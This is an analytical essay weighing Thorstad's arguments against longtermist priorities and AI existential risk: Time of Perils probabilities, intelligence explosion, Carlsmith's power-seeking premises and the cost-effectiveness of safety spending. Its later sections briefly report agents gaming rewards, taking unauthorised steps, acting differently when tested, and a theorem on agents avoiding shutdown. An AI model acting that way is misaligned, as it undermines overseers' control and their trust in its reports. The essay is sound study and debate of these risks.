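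These objections are persuasive, but they leave out the most important argument, which is that an advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk, perhaps as the single power in charge of civilisation. When Thorstad (2022) presented the work to effective altruists in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he claimed only that the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" were too weak. *High risk, low reward* mentions the AI argument in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper.

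In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Larks objected to the omission of AI, saying it is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another commenter, titotal, defended the omission and pointed out that an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. Wei Dai asked what could plausibly pose a 10% risk per century for ever, since an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat.

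The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that some risks do not recur. Asteroids and nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. This alone does not make the gain from reducing risk very large. If AI accounts for half of this century's 20% risk and the other half remains in later centuries, the gain from cutting this century's risk is 2 × f × v. For the multiplier to be in the thousands instead of 2, AI would also have to remove nearly all the other dangers.

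Larks's complaint seems fair. Anyone who believes that AI could overpower humanity has some reason to think that a well-behaved AI could prevent wars and pandemics. That doesn't show that it could hold the risk at 0.01% per century for thousands of centuries. Thorstad doubts that AI will become so capable, for reasons he gives in other papers, but then applying the formula for a constant risk depends on those reasons too.

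### How likely does a safe future have to be?

Thorstad called the Time of Perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, replied that longtermists do not need to show that the hypothesis is probable, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation.

The arithmetic supports him. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, the gain is

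0.01 × 2,000 × f × v + 0.99 × f × v ≈ 21 × f × v

The unlikely safe future contributes about twenty times as much as the likely dangerous one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will ensure our long-term survival, which would raise the safe future's contribution to 100 or 200 times f × v. The safe future contributes less than the dangerous one only if its probability is below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad needs an argument that the probability is about that low to show that the value of reducing existential risk is not much higher than f × v, and *High risk, low reward* does not give one.

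Thorstad replied on his blog in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He argued that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In his view, most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable because they compete with one another, so a claim needs evidence before it deserves even 1%. The Time of Perils hypothesis combines four claims: existential risk is now 10 to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad gave no probability for the combination, but said it was not obvious that it should be near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

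The point about combined claims has some force. The people Thorstad is addressing already accept the first claim, which leaves three. If each of these has a 20% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the combination has a 0.8% chance and contributes 16 × f × v. If each has a 5% chance, the combination contributes only 0.25 × f × v. Neither set of guesses is absurd, so the model does not settle the dispute.

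The carols are a poor comparison, however. Chappell replied under the post that they are far less credible than the Time of Perils, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability. People want to survive and will work to make themselves safer, while nobody is trying to make carols compulsory. That is a reason to give the Time of Perils a probability far higher than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, though it doesn't show how much higher.

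One of Chappell's readers suggested that the risk need not drop suddenly. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, humanity's expected lifespan is infinite. But the first million centuries contribute only about 14 centuries to that expected lifespan. The rest comes from centuries that humanity has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching.

Thorstad also warned that longtermists cannot keep using the same argument. They use it to defend the Time of Perils, then large future populations, then the view that we should act on small probabilities at all, and each use takes some zeroes off their estimate of the value. In the example above, adding a second claim with a 1% chance of being true would reduce the contribution of the safe future from 20 × f × v to 0.2 × f × v.

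The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose criticism of *Three mistakes* prompted part of Thorstad's post, uses figures that leave a much larger margin for error. Even if Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² people has only a 0.01% chance of being right, and Thorstad's objections make reducing the risk 100 times less valuable, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ still saves an expected 10²⁶ lives. But this is the calculation Matthews heard at Google, with slightly different figures, and it is just as Pascalian.

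Chappell's 1% is different. People routinely insure against less likely events, and he says he dismisses Pascalian muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low probability. The argument would become Pascalian if its defenders answered every cut in the probability by imagining a safer future. For example, a 1 in 10 billion chance that the risk falls to 10⁻¹² per century also contributes 20 × f × v. But if the later risk is fixed at 0.01%, the argument stops working when the probability of a safe future falls to 1 in 2,000, long before that probability is minute.

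The chance that a particular programme makes a difference is smaller still. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. If the chance of a safe future is 1%, the programme has about a 1 in 10 million chance of securing one. Thorstad lists several thresholds below which writers have proposed ignoring probabilities. The mathematician Émile Borel's was one in a million, which would rule the programme out unless a safe future had at least a 10% chance. The philosopher Bradley Monton's is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the programme would pass even if that chance were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Thorstad thinks a best-case scenario resting on enough doubtful claims could fall below even Monton's threshold.

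The programme may be cost-effective even without a safe future, though. With ten billion people and a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10¹² life-years in expectation. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 then saves 50 million life-years, at $20 each. That is five times better than Thorstad's benchmark, on the assumption about future risk that he uses against the pessimists. If Greaves and MacAskill overestimate the effect of the money by a factor of 100, the cost rises to $2,000 per life-year, and global health spending is much more cost-effective unless there is a large enough chance of a safe future.

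## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe tiny, moderate or unknown?

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but many people who work on the problem give much higher figures. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. A blogger preparing a magazine article asked people in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, and that nobody gave a tiny probability and then argued that the size of the future made it important.

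These answers are good evidence of what safety workers believe but weak evidence about the risk because, as the blogger notes, people who conclude that AI will soon kill everyone are more likely to take jobs trying to stop it. The blogger's own guess was about 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates more systematically in a tournament in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

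| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These estimates can't be compared directly with the safety workers' answers because they cover very different periods. Spread evenly over time, a 10% risk in one decade is about 1% a year, and a 3% risk by 2100 is about 0.04% a year. Carlsmith's figure also covers a permanent loss of human control, which need not involve extinction. The tournament took place before much of the recent progress in AI, so its participants might answer differently today.

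Even so, the superforecasters' median is almost four times the probability that Greaves and MacAskill assume. A critic who thinks the baseline probability is tiny has to argue that nearly all these people are wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Will AI improve itself explosively?

Thorstad does think such figures lack support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it will then quickly far surpass it. That would require growth that is both extremely fast and sustained. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

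Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often doesn't last. A model published in 1960 extrapolated world population growth and had the population reaching infinity in 2026.

Another is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

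Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time but not the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

His last reason is that ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

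Thorstad then considers two arguments for the hypothesis. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat greater than the average person's, helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

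Bostrom's argument uses a formula in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. But effort was not constant, and the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity implies that improving hardware became harder.

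Thorstad is right about the history, but an explosion is possible even if improvement keeps getting harder. Commenting on Harris's summary of the paper, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI argued that standard economic growth models predict explosive growth, despite diminishing returns to research, once AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI.

For example, suppose each doubling of AI capability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research AI systems do in a year. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that just under 7, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth slows down.

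Thorstad's evidence from Moore's law is on the explosive side of this line. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. That would not prevent an explosion if each doubling also doubled the research workforce. But it is doubtful that it would, because faster chips don't automatically make more or better researchers, and the bottlenecks and physical limits would remain.

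Thorstad replied to Sevilla that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since one can always assume faster growth to offset them. He wanted a strong argument that such assumptions are true. He added that his paper concerns intelligence, not the economy, and that most economists are sceptical of an economic explosion anyway. Harris supported the distinction between intelligence and the economy, arguing that AI could automate most work and still be unable to overpower humanity.

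Other philosophers have defended weaker versions of the singularity hypothesis. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, argue that a weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A reader objected that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would share the same blind spots and so achieve less than a thousand different people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are very unlikely but maintains that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in dangerous ways.

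Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion are strongest against versions in which growth reaches infinity in 18 months, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an explosion at all. Thorstad replies that slower progress would give rivals and governments time to react, that less powerful systems might be unable to destroy or permanently subdue humanity, and that a more distant threat is less urgent. These are good reasons to lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though they don't determine by how much.

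### Would AI seek catastrophic amounts of power?

Carlsmith's argument has six premises: (1) by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building attractive agents with the wrong goals; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people; (5) this will disempower all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe.

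Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the premises about goals and power-seeking. Their defenders rely on instrumental convergence, and he thinks they run three claims together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

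Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few commit robbery to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Only a claim about the last of these, trying to rule the world, would support Carlsmith's conclusion, and that claim needs a separate argument.

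Carlsmith also concedes, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that classic arguments for AI risk assume systems that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to seek power involves more complicated trade-offs.

The usual argument for the last claim is that training will give AI systems the wrong goals. There are many small examples. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea also has the wrong goals. The argument depends on failures on a vastly larger scale, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

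He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that aim, and asked whether it would infect all living humans. It refused, saying the aim was to save lives and eradicate suffering.

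The answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, which is some evidence against Russell's story. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would act, because a model may not do what it says it would. By 2026 developers had reported AI agents taking unauthorised steps to finish a task, and models behaving differently when they seemed to recognise a test. These findings support the claim that AI systems will sometimes take steps that help them reach a goal against people's wishes, but they are far from showing that a system would disempower humanity.

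Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed, roughly, that if we shuffle the rewards attached to an agent's possible states, at least as many arrangements favour keeping options open as closing them off. Suppose a patient agent will settle in one of ten states, one of which is being shut down. If we shuffle the rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a tenth of the time, so the agent will usually avoid it.

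Thorstad objects by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are 90 such states and nine others, the same reasoning implies that the agent will end up in Dreamland ten times out of eleven. So either AI is easy to make harmless, or the agent will notice that the dream states are all much alike, in which case we can't predict much about its behavior by counting states. More generally, developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Similarly, someone who helps an old lady across the road didn't avoid robbing her by luck, however many crimes were possible. These objections defeat the theorem as a forecast, but they don't settle whether training will produce decent goals.

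Suppose that each of Carlsmith's six premises has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all six are true is then 4.7%, close to his original estimate. If Thorstad's objections persuade us to give the two premises he disputes only 10% each, that chance falls to 0.13%, and at 1% each it falls to about 1 in 77,000. To justify a much smaller probability, we would need strong grounds for thinking that the premises are false, but most of Thorstad's objections show only that nobody has given good enough reasons to think they are true.

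### Low probabilities and unknown ones

In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that existential risk is substantially lower than many effective altruists believe. The series starts with climate change and goes on to Carlsmith's report, which Thorstad had reviewed, giving a much lower probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith did. He concludes that risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern shifts towards the risks that are hardest to study.

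This pattern has an innocent explanation. If ten possible threats each seem to have a 10% chance of being serious, and researchers can study only nine of them and find all nine harmless, people will sensibly worry most about the tenth. The nine false alarms are a reason to lower the estimate for the tenth somewhat, but a threat isn't unlikely just because it is hard to study.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection, that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to guide public policy. They don't claim to know that it is low. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists use physics to estimate asteroid risk, but they have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and the judgements of informed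 people differ by a factor of 100 or more.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the one without this limit is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

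Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that depend on a high estimate of the risk, such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if the risk is unknown, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or in their claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

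The risk can be hard to estimate without being tiny. Suppose an official is 90% confident that it is one in a million and puts the remaining 10% on the AI experts' median estimate of 3%. The overall probability is then about 0.3%. To get it below 1 in 100,000, the official would have to be more than 99.97% sure of the low figure, which is hard to justify if nobody can estimate the risk.

### How much must $1 billion achieve?

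Thorstad wrote in reply to a reader of his series that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own. He added that most plausible ways to resist the focus on existential risk involve arguing that the risk is a fair bit lower than that.

We can test this without counting future generations. If the best charities save a life for $5,000, then $1 billion spent on them saves 200,000 lives. To save as many in expectation by preventing the deaths of 8 billion people, $1 billion of AI safety work must lower the probability of extinction by

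200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 25 in a million

This is the required difference-making probability. How demanding it is depends on the baseline:

| Baseline probability of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 3% | 0.08% |
| 0.38% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.0025% | all of it |

If the baseline is below 25 in a million, AI safety can't match the best charities on this measure, however well people spend the money. The calculation also overstates the value of AI safety if the danger is decades away, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

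Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would lower the risk by at least 10 in a million. A reduction of 10 in a million would save 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. That is two and a half times what the charities spend to save a life, but far less than the roughly $9 million that governments commonly spend. At $9 million a life, a reduction of about 1.4 in 100 million would justify the $1 billion.

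Nobody has measured whether $1 billion of safety work achieves either figure. Researchers can test whether a technique finds a hidden goal in a particular model, but estimating from the result how much the probability of extinction changes takes a lot of guesswork. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that we also don't know what would happen without the spending, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. If half the money paid for work that the companies would have done anyway, the other half would have to lower the risk by the full 25 in a million.
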